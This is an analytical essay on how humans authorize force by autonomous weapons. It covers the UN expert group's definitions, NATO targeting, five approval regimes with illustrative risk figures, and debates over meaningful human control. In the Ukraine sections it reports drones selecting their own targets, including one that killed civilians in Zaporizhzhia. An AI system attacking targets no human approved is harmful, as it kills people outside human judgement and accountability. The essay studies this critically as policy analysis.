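# Human authorization of force by autonomous weapons: the possible regimes and the case for a shared best practice

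## What it means to authorize force, and what an autonomous weapon changes

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Simple ones have long existed, such as mines and warships' close-in guns when crews set them to fire by themselves at incoming missiles. A person still decides to lay the mine or switch on the gun. Authorization is this human decision to permit force, whether against one named target or against any target that meets set conditions. With an autonomous weapon, a person still makes this decision, but makes it earlier and knows less about what the weapon will hit.

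Governments have argued about these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted the convention in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The convention's member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons, where 128 states, by Reuters' count (2026), have been working by consensus on a non-binding text. The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. In November the member states gave themselves two more years to turn that work into an instrument, but did not agree that it would be a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of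 the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that also takes part in the talks, wants a treaty. It has a mandate to promote and strengthen international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict.

### The people behind one air strike

Suppose NATO plans to bomb an ammunition depot, following its actual targeting procedure. Ekelhof (2018) described the procedure's main stages in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* after reading the doctrine, attending targeting courses and wargames, and talking to more than fifty military practitioners.

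Before anyone considers the depot as a target, the North Atlantic Council, where representatives of the member states sit, decides that the alliance should intervene. It then issues political guidance that includes objectives, a desired end state, constraints, and sets of approved targets. Ekelhof calls this guidance often very broad and vague, but it already narrows the choice of targets, since the depot can be considered for attack only if it falls within an approved set. Governments also settle the rules of engagement, the orders that define when, where and against whom their militaries may use force. Under these rules, a commander in the field can often approve routine strikes, while those with a high expected civilian toll need approval from someone more senior.

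The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns the guidance into tasks, such as cutting off the enemy's artillery supply, and passes on the limits on collateral damage. The staff then develop targets. Intelligence analysts study the depot, check that the intelligence about it is reliable, confirm that an attack would serve the objectives and be lawful, nominate it as a target, and rank it against others on a prioritized list. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting, so the decision to kill does not rest with the pilot alone. Other specialists work out which weapon would produce the desired effect and how much of it to use.

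A legal adviser reads the file along the way. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the conduct of hostilities, obliges its parties to make such advisers available to commanders, and the adviser's main questions come from three rules of IHL:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
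- **Proportionality.** Nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** Forces must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to avoid harming them, or at least to minimize the harm. Choosing a smaller bomb or a night-time strike can count.

A commander with the authority to permit the attack, rather than the adviser, approves it, answers for it, and assigns it to a unit. This commander is the authorizer. The aircrew plan the flight. Near the target, they or a controller who can see it check that the depot still matches the file, and then someone releases the weapon. If a column of refugees has stopped at the gate, the crew can abort. Additional Protocol I requires them to abort if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one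 or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Afterwards, the staff assess the damage and use the result in the next round.

Responsibility for authorizing the strike was spread across several stages. The council permitted a category of targets, the commander permitted the depot, and the crew judged on arrival that the permission still held. Ekelhof argues that people select targets at several of these stages, some with no direct connection to any weapon, and she criticizes the debate on autonomous weapons for considering only the weapon. In real operations, phases overlap and staff return to earlier ones, and against a fleeting target they may have to compress most of the process into minutes. A long chain of approvals also doesn't prove that anyone thought carefully. US Air Force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns that staff absorbed in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target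 servicing".

### Three definitions of the weapon

Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by AWS* that most definitions treat the capacity to select and engage (apply force to) targets without human intervention as the defining feature of an autonomous weapon. There is less agreement beyond that.

Paragraph 25 of the GGE's September report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", the engagement must result in loss of life, and all of this must happen "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

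The US defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 definition covers any weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". It expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives much the same core definition and adds how the weapon works. After a human activates the system, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement and radar signals, and a match with a generalized "target profile" triggers the strike. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. Mines qualify. Close-in guns, active protection systems and certain loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) either qualify or have modes that do.

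These texts would classify some weapons differently. A gun that shoots down missiles is autonomous under the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions. Its status under paragraph 25 is doubtful, because destroying a missile usually kills nobody and the phrase about loss of life, taken literally, excludes the gun. Paragraph 25 also lacks the words "once activated", so it could be argued that a person watching, ready to press a stop button, is an intervening human and that the system falls outside the description while that person is there. The American text rules out this argument by explicitly including supervised systems.

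The American definition is itself disputed, however. The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator", and the 2023 version dropped "human". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* interprets the deletion as leaving room for machines to activate other machines. This reading seems strained, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person. To make the word cover a machine, the article relies on legal dictionaries, in which a corporation can be a person, and then imagines a corporation that uses AI to make decisions. Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons whom the article quotes, held that the core of the definition had not changed. The American wording is still under discussion, and in July *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update.

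Aurel Sari, the lawyer who wrote the working paper on target selection, analyzed the GGE's formula in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and judged it a mixed success. He starts with the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts had stricter wording; the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), for example, had "a functionally integrated combination". Sari reads functional integration as excluding anything the weapon could work without. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so under that wording the station was not part of the weapon.

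"Operating together" has no such filter. In a networked force, one sensor may pick up a candidate target, a second node may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. The components that make up "the weapon" then change too, and it isn't always possible to specify them in advance. The GGE's chair had told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one and merely avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this, with good reason. Engineers design a launcher and a missile to function as one thing, whereas a distant radar and a drone can exchange data without anyone having designed them as a weapon.

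Sari's other complaint is that the word "capable", read literally, may cover parts of a network simply because they *could* contribute to identifying, selecting or engaging a target. States might then have to treat assets that are neither weapons nor means of warfare as weapon components, and put them through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Sari says it is unclear whether anyone intended this breadth, though he does not call it a flaw in itself.

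On its own, this complaint is the weaker one. A capability test is not new, since the December 2025 draft already said "can identify, select, and engage" and the Pentagon's definition also uses "can". Paragraph 25 also applies the test to the combination as a whole, not to each part. The two phrases cause difficulty together, because the capability test covers much more once almost anything can belong to the combination. A commander who cannot tell which sensors and software belong to the weapon does not know exactly what the approval covers. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the July draft of the paragraph as "workable and principled" and asked states not to weaken it, but the paper predates the final wording.

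### Piloted drones, and software that only advises

A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, but it is not autonomous, because a person elsewhere picks the target and decides to fire. The chain behind the depot strike stays the same. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that software may help such a drone navigate or recognise objects without taking over the decision. The ICRC likewise does not count a weapon as autonomous if its autonomy extends only to navigation or to locking on to a target that someone has already defined.

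A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions but does not itself attack. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to host, manage and automate parts of its targeting work, and Israel keeps AI-enabled databases that track thousands of possible targets ahead of a conflict, according to the Royal United Services Institute's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026). The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI observed that the characterization of autonomous weapons in an earlier GGE draft would not cover such software.

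Decision-support systems work in the middle of the chain, where the analysts are, while an autonomous weapon takes over the end of it. An authorizer who relies on decision support still gets a particular target to approve or refuse. That approval may mean little if the software produces targets faster than people can check them, but that is a separate problem. Ekelhof thinks autonomous technology in the targeting process could increase human control by giving people a better understanding of the situation, but could reduce it if armed forces introduce the technology carelessly.

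The boundary between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends more on the person's role than on the code. A program that recognises tanks in drone footage is decision support while an officer reads its output and decides whether to attack. The same program becomes part of an autonomous weapon when it is connected directly to a launcher. Under the GGE's looser wording, that connection may be temporary, which makes the boundary harder to police than it appears from the two labels.

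### Approving conditions instead of a target

The same commander might instead send a loitering munition over a valley for two hours to destroy armoured vehicles. The mandate, the rules of engagement and the intelligence work can all proceed as they did for the depot, but the commander now approves a target profile, an area and a period, and may never see the vehicle that the weapon destroys. According to the ICRC, users of an autonomous weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where. Unless somebody is supervising the weapon, the crew's last look at the target is also lost.

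All the legal judgements therefore have to happen before activation. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. How hard this is depends on the target. A tank will almost certainly still be a military objective in two hours. A utility truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they use it, and a similar truck may be carrying civilians out of the fighting. A soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality is also harder to judge, because the civilian toll depends on who is near the target, and the authorizer doesn't know exactly where or when the weapon will strike.

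The ICRC calls for strict limits on the targets, area, duration and situations of use, and for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, was more permissive, arguing that forces may lawfully use such weapons in many situations if they follow steps like NATO's and if humans keep deciding when and how to employ the system under the conditions of the moment. Both treat the decision to deploy as central, but they differ over how much the person making it can foresee, which surely differs between a warship and a town.

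Most current uses of autonomous weapons are among the easier cases. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. A crew that switches on a close-in gun in the open sea has approved the conditions for firing, but can predict fairly well what will meet them.

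Some cases from Ukraine are harder. Two years ago a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, and the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy describing the method: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. A person who launches drones this way approves an area but sets hardly any conditions on what they may attack inside it.

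On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Human operators had sent it there, but the weapon's own system most likely selected the final target, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed to the missing antenna for human piloting and to an onboard computer with pretrained target categories. Investigators who examined the wreckage believed that the software had picked out propane tanks. Nobody outside the Russian forces knows what the person who sent the drone thought they were approving.

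Foresight of this kind requires a weapon that behaves predictably, but states removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the GGE's final text in the last session, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control.

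Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC acknowledges other views but holds that each strike is an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, so that person must have assessed distinction, proportionality and precautions by then. If the attack began only when the weapon selected a particular vehicle, the law would require a human judgement at that moment, and no human would be there to make it unless someone was supervising the weapon.

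## Five ways a human can authorize an autonomous attack

Suppose intelligence staff expect twelve enemy armoured vehicles to drive down a country road within the next six hours. The road passes a village, and the villagers use it too. A brigade commander has armed drones whose software can recognise vehicles, and wants to destroy the column before it reaches a bridge. This invented case helps compare five authorization regimes, which are sets of rules on who may authorize an attack, when, on what information, within what limits, and how the permission ends.

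A human still picks every target under two of the five regimes, target-by-target approval and approval before the final approach. A weapon used this way isn't autonomous under the ICRC's definition. Both regimes still belong in the comparison because the same drone can often operate in several modes, and a commander who won't let it choose its own targets needs one of these two.

### Target-by-target approval

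A human approves each attack on an identified target immediately before it happens. A reconnaissance drone over the road sends back video. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, confirms that the lead vehicle is a tank, looks for civilians nearby and permits one attack on that tank. An attack on the next vehicle needs a new approval. The authorizer knows what the video and the intelligence show at that moment, which is recent but may be wrong. The permission ends with the attack, or earlier if the scene changes. If the link to the drone fails before the approval arrives, the drone must hold its fire.

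The Royal Air Force moved to this regime with its Brimstone missile. The early version could only find targets by itself, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance that would let a person select the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) recount the episode in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* and take it as evidence that even the main users of such weapons have doubts about autonomy in attack.

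### Approval before the final approach

A human picks the target and the weapon completes the attack alone, often after losing contact. Both sides in Ukraine now do this routinely. The pilot finds a target through the drone's camera and marks it, and software steers the drone for the last seconds even if the link drops. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

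Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact because of Russian jamming. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that the Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose the satellites in a steep dive even without jamming.

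For the column, the authorizer knows the same things as under target-by-target approval, but only until the drone locks on. The pilot can still break off the attack after that, but nobody can once the link fails. The permission ends at impact. The time from lock to impact can be very short. In September Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones that had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. But the regime depends on the software tracking the vehicle that the pilot marked. If it loses a tank behind trees and picks up a tractor on the other side, the drone attacks something that nobody approved.

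Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, is harder to classify. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and activated their warheads automatically when they detected targets, according to УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. If a pilot had already marked a particular bomber, this was approval before the final approach. If the drone had to find any bomber on the airfield, the humans had approved a type of target and a place, which is closer to advance approval.

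### Supervision with power to stop

The system attacks unless a human supervisor intervenes in time. Crews use this regime when they run air-defence systems such as the American Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS in automatic mode to shoot down incoming shells and missiles. The commander who orders the automatic mode approves a class of targets, and the supervisor, who may be much more junior, can veto each attack. The supervisor sees what the system is about to shoot at and perhaps little else. Permission lasts until the supervisor stops an attack or switches the mode off.

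A drone circling over the road might send the supervisor a picture of each vehicle it has selected and attack 20 seconds later unless the supervisor presses a button. Because silence counts as permission, a supervisor who looks away for those 20 seconds has allowed the attack. Air-defence accidents and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much) also give reason to doubt how often a supervisor would use the veto.

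A failed link matters less on a warship, where the supervisor sits close to the gun, than on a drone over a distant road. When the drone loses contact, it must either hold its fire or carry on. If it carries on, nobody is supervising it, and it is operating under advance approval whether or not the commander meant to give any. The commander therefore has to decide before launch which it will do.

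### Advance approval within limits

A human approves a target profile, an area and a period, and the weapon chooses the targets within them. For example, a commander might approve attacks on tracked armoured vehicles along three kilometres of road for the next six hours. The commander has intelligence about the enemy column and the usual traffic, and may have seen the road at launch, but doesn't know which vehicles will match the profile. Permission ends when the period runs out or the weapon has spent its warhead. The commander can end it sooner only if a recall signal can reach the weapon. If the link fails, the weapon continues, so it needs its own clock and its own way to locate the area's boundary, preferably one that works when the enemy jams satellite navigation.

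Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition, can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, with no human involvement after activation. Its target profile is narrow because air-defence radars emit a fairly distinctive signal. But Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an enemy can move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital during those hours, and the radar's signal carries no information about what is nearby.

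The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July seem to have flown under an advance approval with much weaker limits. Operators sent about six of them toward a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front without designating a target, as Hindustan Times recounts, and the drones had no radio link to recall them. One missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, so a narrower target profile would probably not have saved those people. A pilot with a working link might have hit the same wall, but could also have seen the people and turned away.

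The evidence that these drones chose their own targets comes from the Ukrainian side. Investigators cite the missing antennas, the computer with its target categories, terrain images stored for navigation, and the lack of transmissions from any drone in the group. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, notes that the Times article has no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Outsiders are therefore less able to check the claim about that drone, though the lack of transmissions from the whole group supports it.

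In Ukraine's ten-drone test, the drones flew only three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then attacked whatever they found, with no video and no connection, according to a New Scientist account reproduced in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026). The people who launched them had no direct evidence of what the drones had hit. They sent camera drones to look, found dead Russian soldiers, and concluded that the test drones had killed them, according to *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian news report.

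### Standing approval

Permission stays in force until someone withdraws it, and nobody watches each attack. The oldest example is a minefield. To stop the column, the commander could have anti-vehicle mines laid in the road, and the target profile would be anything heavy enough to set one off. The commander knows what the road was like on the day the mines were laid. The permission lasts until somebody clears or disables them, and by then the person who gave it may have left the army. Most mines have no communications link. If the weapon does have one, losing it doesn't affect the attacks, and people notice the failure only when they try to withdraw the permission.

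A mine that switches itself off after thirty days belongs under advance approval, because its permission has an end date. A supervised weapon can come under standing approval if its crew leaves it in automatic mode and stops watching. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a sentry robot on the border with North Korea, can reportedly operate with full autonomy, but its hardware permits several regimes, so the one it works under depends on its crew's orders.

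### How an advance approval grows stale

A commander who approves attacks six hours ahead relies on a picture of the road that was accurate at launch. Suppose there were no civilians on it then, and that civilian vehicles enter the approved area at random, at an average rate of 0.5 an hour. Divide a period of *t* hours into many short slices. The chance that no vehicle enters during one slice is slightly below 1. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance that none enters during the whole period, and as the slices get shorter this product approaches e^(−0.5t). The chance that at least one vehicle has entered is therefore:

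1 − e^(−0.5t)

After 10 minutes it is about 8 percent, after an hour 39 percent, and after six hours 95 percent. These figures are illustrative, since the rate of 0.5 does not come from a real road.

The 95 percent is the chance that "there are no civilians on this road" has stopped being true at some point. It is not the chance that the drone kills a civilian, because the vehicle may have left again or the drone may correctly ignore it. The chance of a new arrival still differs greatly between regimes. It is 0.25 percent during the 18 seconds of a locked final approach, whereas about 84 civilian vehicles would come through during a standing approval that lasts a week.

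The commander can reduce the risk to civilian vehicles by shortening the period, changing the area or narrowing the target profile. If three-quarters of the civilian traffic runs between the village and a nearby town, choosing a stretch on the far side of the village cuts the rate from 0.5 to 0.125 vehicles an hour. A narrower target profile lowers the chance that the weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target. Suppose a loose profile (any large vehicle with a hot engine) matches one civilian vehicle in ten, and a strict one (a tracked vehicle with a turret) matches one in a hundred. If each vehicle matches with probability *q*, the chance of at least one false match in *t* hours at the original rate of 0.5 vehicles an hour is 1 − e^(−0.5qt).

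| Illustrative chance of at least one such event | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicle enters the original area | 8% | 63% | 95% |
| Civilian vehicle enters the redrawn area | 2% | 22% | 53% |
| Civilian vehicle in the original area matches the loose profile | 0.8% | 10% | 26% |
| Civilian vehicle in the original area matches the strict profile | 0.08% | 1% | 3% |

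Each adjustment has limits. A shorter period helps only if somebody looks at the road again before renewing the approval. Thirty-six consecutive ten-minute approvals, renewed without another look, cover the same six hours and carry the same 95 percent. Halving the stretch of road helps less than one might expect, because a car that drives the whole road still enters the shorter stretch, although it spends less time there. The strict profile does not protect a family whose car is next to a real tank, and it also lets the column's ammunition trucks through, which the commander may not accept.

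The formula is probably too optimistic in assuming that vehicles arrive independently and at a steady rate. Civilians in a war often flee together, and an approaching armoured column is a likely reason for them to flee, so the rate could jump just when the drone starts finding targets.

### Rank and number of approvers

In any of the five regimes, the person who authorizes the attack can hold any rank. For example, a minister could order a minefield, and a sergeant could approve each drone strike. Who decides is separate from what they decide and when, but people often confuse the two and assume that approval by someone senior means tighter control.

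Delegating downward gives the decision to someone who can see the road and saves the time that a request up the chain would take. Reserving it for senior command makes more sense when a mistake would have consequences beyond the battle, for example near the border of a neutral state, or when a strike may kill many civilians. But if headquarters needs fifteen minutes to answer and the column needs eight to pass, reserving the decision amounts to a refusal, unless the commander asks hours ahead. In that case the senior officer approves a profile, an area and a period, and a rule meant to tighten control results in a decision based on older information.

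Two-person approval requires two people to agree before an attack. Suppose that each of them, working alone, would miss 30 percent of the attacks that ought to be stopped. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 percent. If they look at the same screen and rely on the same software label, their mistakes will mostly coincide and the figure will stay near 30 percent. The second person therefore helps most when they have a different source of information, such as a second drone or a liaison officer who knows when local villagers travel. Each approver may also leave the hard thinking to the other, so one of them should remain the authorizer who answers for the attack.

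### Amoroso and Tamburrini's demanding default

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, want states to settle much of the choice of regime by agreement, rather than have armed forces leave it to each commander. Their five-level scale of human control, slightly modified from one by Noel Sharkey, corresponds roughly to the five regimes.

| Level | Who does what | Nearest regime |
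|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Target-by-target approval; approval before the final approach |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses among them | Target-by-target approval |
| L3 | Software selects the target and a human must approve it | Target-by-target approval |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a human can override it | Supervision with power to stop |
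| L5 | Software selects and attacks according to goals set at planning or activation | Advance approval; standing approval |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would keep every weapon at L1 or L2 unless states expressly agree on an exception. They call these exceptions bridge rules and write them in if-then form. The "if" part describes the mission and its targets, the place (above all whether civilians are there), and how the weapon works. The "then" part gives the level of control required.

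They suggest several exceptions. L4 may be acceptable for weapons that only defend against objects such as incoming missiles. L3 may be acceptable for targets that humans have already chosen at the planning stage, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It may also be acceptable for attacks on people or crewed vehicles on the high seas or in deserts without civilians, because a human who must approve the attack can still notice that someone is surrendering or wounded. If a weapon can loiter, learn or operate in swarms, that should count in favour of L1 or L2. They rule out L5 unless the limits on space and time are so strict that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a human.

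The default rests on three roles that they think humans must keep. A human has to be able to catch the weapon's mistakes before they harm civilians. Somebody has to be criminally responsible if an attack amounts to a war crime. And moral agents, which machines are not, should make the decisions about people's lives.

The argument about mistakes is that a person can catch some of the software's errors even if the software does better overall. In tests designed to fool them, machine-vision systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which a person would hardly ever do. This argument seems right to me, but it assumes that the approver has enough time and information to notice the error.

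Staleness can also affect responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's account of control. Roughly, a commander controls an outcome if ordering it would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and not ordering it would prevent it. A commander can claim such control only while the battlefield resembles the one they had in mind. Six hours later it may not, and the commander can then claim not to have known what the weapon would encounter. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's view, that defense could reduce or remove the commander's responsibility, and perhaps nobody else in the chain would be guilty of a crime either.

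Under these rules the column gets L1 or L2 because the vehicles have crews, the mission is offensive, the targets are moving and there is a village nearby. Software could list the vehicles, but a human would have to choose among them. A munition could lock on to a chosen tank for the final approach, since Amoroso and Tamburrini put munitions that home in on a preselected target at L1. Neither supervision alone nor advance approval would be enough. The Harpy, used as its makers intended, would need an exception that these rules give little reason to grant.

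### Whether war is too varied for fixed levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini partly accept the objection that no table of levels can anticipate what a commander will face. They reject any single level for all weapons, and they object to a total ban on autonomy because it would take away missile defences that nobody has seriously challenged. They also reject the opposite approach, which they attribute to the Dutch government, of treating control at the planning stage as enough. They argue that this can work for a depot whose position is known, but helps little with targets that turn up during an operation.

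The remaining objection is more to their procedure than to their levels. Every exception needs international agreement, and states took more than a decade in Geneva to produce a non-binding text. An army facing a new threat would have to wait for a bridge rule, accept the default, or break it. Defenders can answer that the delay is intended, since it leaves the burden on whoever wants less human control. That answer is more convincing for a planned weapon purchase than for an army under attack.

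Another difficulty is that L5 covers very different weapons, from a drone that searches for tanks for ten minutes over empty desert to a minefield that outlasts the war. Amoroso and Tamburrini's own examples show this difficulty. In one, a salvo of missiles is fired at a specific line of enemy tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Each missile seems to choose its own target, which looks like L5, but they treat the whole attack as L1 because the human defined the mission so precisely. They do not treat a Brimstone missile searching a designated box as L1, although they call it a borderline case. The difference is that a human has already identified the tanks the salvo is fired at, but only believes that there are tanks in the box.

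I think that is the right distinction, but it depends on how recently a human identified the targets, how large the area is and what else could match the profile, which the level numbers do not include. The demanding default holds up reasonably well against the objection, but a workable list of exceptions would have to state the level and also set limits on time, area and profile.

### The military case: speed

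Missile defence is the best argument for delegating decisions to a machine. If a ship detects ten missiles 15 kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres a second, the crew have 50 seconds, or five seconds per missile (these figures are again illustrative). If the crew had to approve each target separately, the missiles would probably sink the ship. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme makes an exception for defensive systems, so missile defence is a weak argument against it.

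This argument is weaker for attacks on land. If twelve vehicles pass in eight minutes, an officer has 40 seconds for each, which is tight but feasible if the video is already on screen. The attacker also often has some choice over when to begin. But some land targets, such as a missile launcher that fires and drives off, are exposed more briefly, and even a short approval may give them time to escape.

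The shortage of people is a more serious problem than reaction time. УНІАН reports that Ukraine, whose army is smaller than Russia's, sees autonomy as a way to reduce the number of decisions each operator must make and perhaps let one person run many systems. One officer cannot manage thirty roads. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, add that drone pilots suffer from fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and lead to mistakes, while AI does not tire. More trained approvers would help with both problems, but an army that is losing people may not have them. For such an army, strict approval rules mean fewer attacks, which is a disadvantage in a defensive war.

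Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that requiring human approval keeps the pace of attacks within human reaction times, which makes it less likely that autonomous weapons on two sides will set each other off and start a conflict nobody intended. This benefit depends on both sides following the rule. A state that slows down alone puts itself at a military disadvantage and gains little stability.

### The military case: jamming

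Jamming can cut different connections, and each needs a different remedy. If a drone loses satellite navigation, it can find its way by comparing camera images with stored maps, as some Ukrainian systems do, and a human can still choose the target. If it loses the link to its operator in the last seconds before impact, it only needs to stay locked on the target already chosen. Only a drone that has no link when it finds a target needs permission to choose one by itself.

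Ukraine's experience suggests that the milder remedies can achieve a lot. Its defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides on the use of the technology. Zhluktenko said that all the systems now on the battlefield keep a human substantially involved. These claims come from one side in a war, which has an interest in appearing responsible. But Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, also reports that pilots still fly the drones to the target by hand, and judges full autonomy hardly desirable militarily.

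There are good military reasons for that reluctance. A specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or the army that launched it. According to *Potrjeno*, Ukrainian officials said in June that Ukraine prohibits AI from taking the final step in an attack on a human target because keeping a human operator at that step reduces friendly fire and civilian casualties.

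Ukraine is nevertheless preparing to operate with no link at all. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said it had been testing a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilian had died, according to Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. Those tests may be compatible with a prohibition covering only human targets, though people can easily be in or near a fuel store or a vehicle.

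The options for the commander at the road depend largely on where the jamming starts. If a pilot can see the column for even a few seconds before losing the signal, approval before the final approach is enough. If the enemy jams the whole valley, the commander must either approve the attack in advance, with tight limits, or let the column pass. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would usually require letting it pass. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the column will do at the bridge and who is likely to be on the road.

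## When a human approval is real and when it is a formality

If the brigade commander requires an officer to approve every attack on the column, the officer has about 40 seconds for each vehicle. One officer might use them to study the video, ask what it doesn't show and hold the drone back if something looks wrong. Another might see only a red box that the software has drawn around a vehicle, or have six more vehicles waiting on the screen, or know that the drone will attack whatever the answer. The second officer's approval is nominal, because it is given without the knowledge, time or power to decide otherwise. A log of approvals would probably record both the same way.

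### Three phrases for the human role

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 and called for such control over each attack. Other campaigners and many governments adopted the phrase. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, credit the phrase with moving the UN talks past the search for a universal definition of the weapons, which had slowed the talks.

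People disagree about how much "meaningful human control" requires. Roff and Moyes (2016), in a briefing paper for Article 36, asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) requires less. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon. A commander who studied the road carefully and then released a drone for six hours with no radio link could claim to meet these conditions. The same mission would be hard to defend under Roff and Moyes's conditions, because nobody could intervene.

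Since 2012, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons has said that designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version kept that phrase. In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the US government explained that no fixed level suits every weapon and that judgment over force does not require manual control of the weapon. This flexibility is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship at sea and a drone over a village require different involvement from the people in charge. But the phrase includes no test for whether a level is inappropriate, so the military using the weapon largely decides for itself.

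Diplomats have produced further variants, such as "human-machine interaction" and "human oversight". Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that governments agree on the principle but not on what quality of control would satisfy it, and that military habit sets the standard instead. She cites a SIPRI estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems, whose designers have been automating tasks since the 1960s. If crews routinely have a couple of seconds to authorize or stop an attack, that comes to seem normal without anyone having to negotiate the standard or write it down.

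Bode also leads the AutoPractices Project, the research project behind the newest of the three phrases, "human agency". Its *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a set of recommended practices that 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields helped to write. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects in the relevant context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

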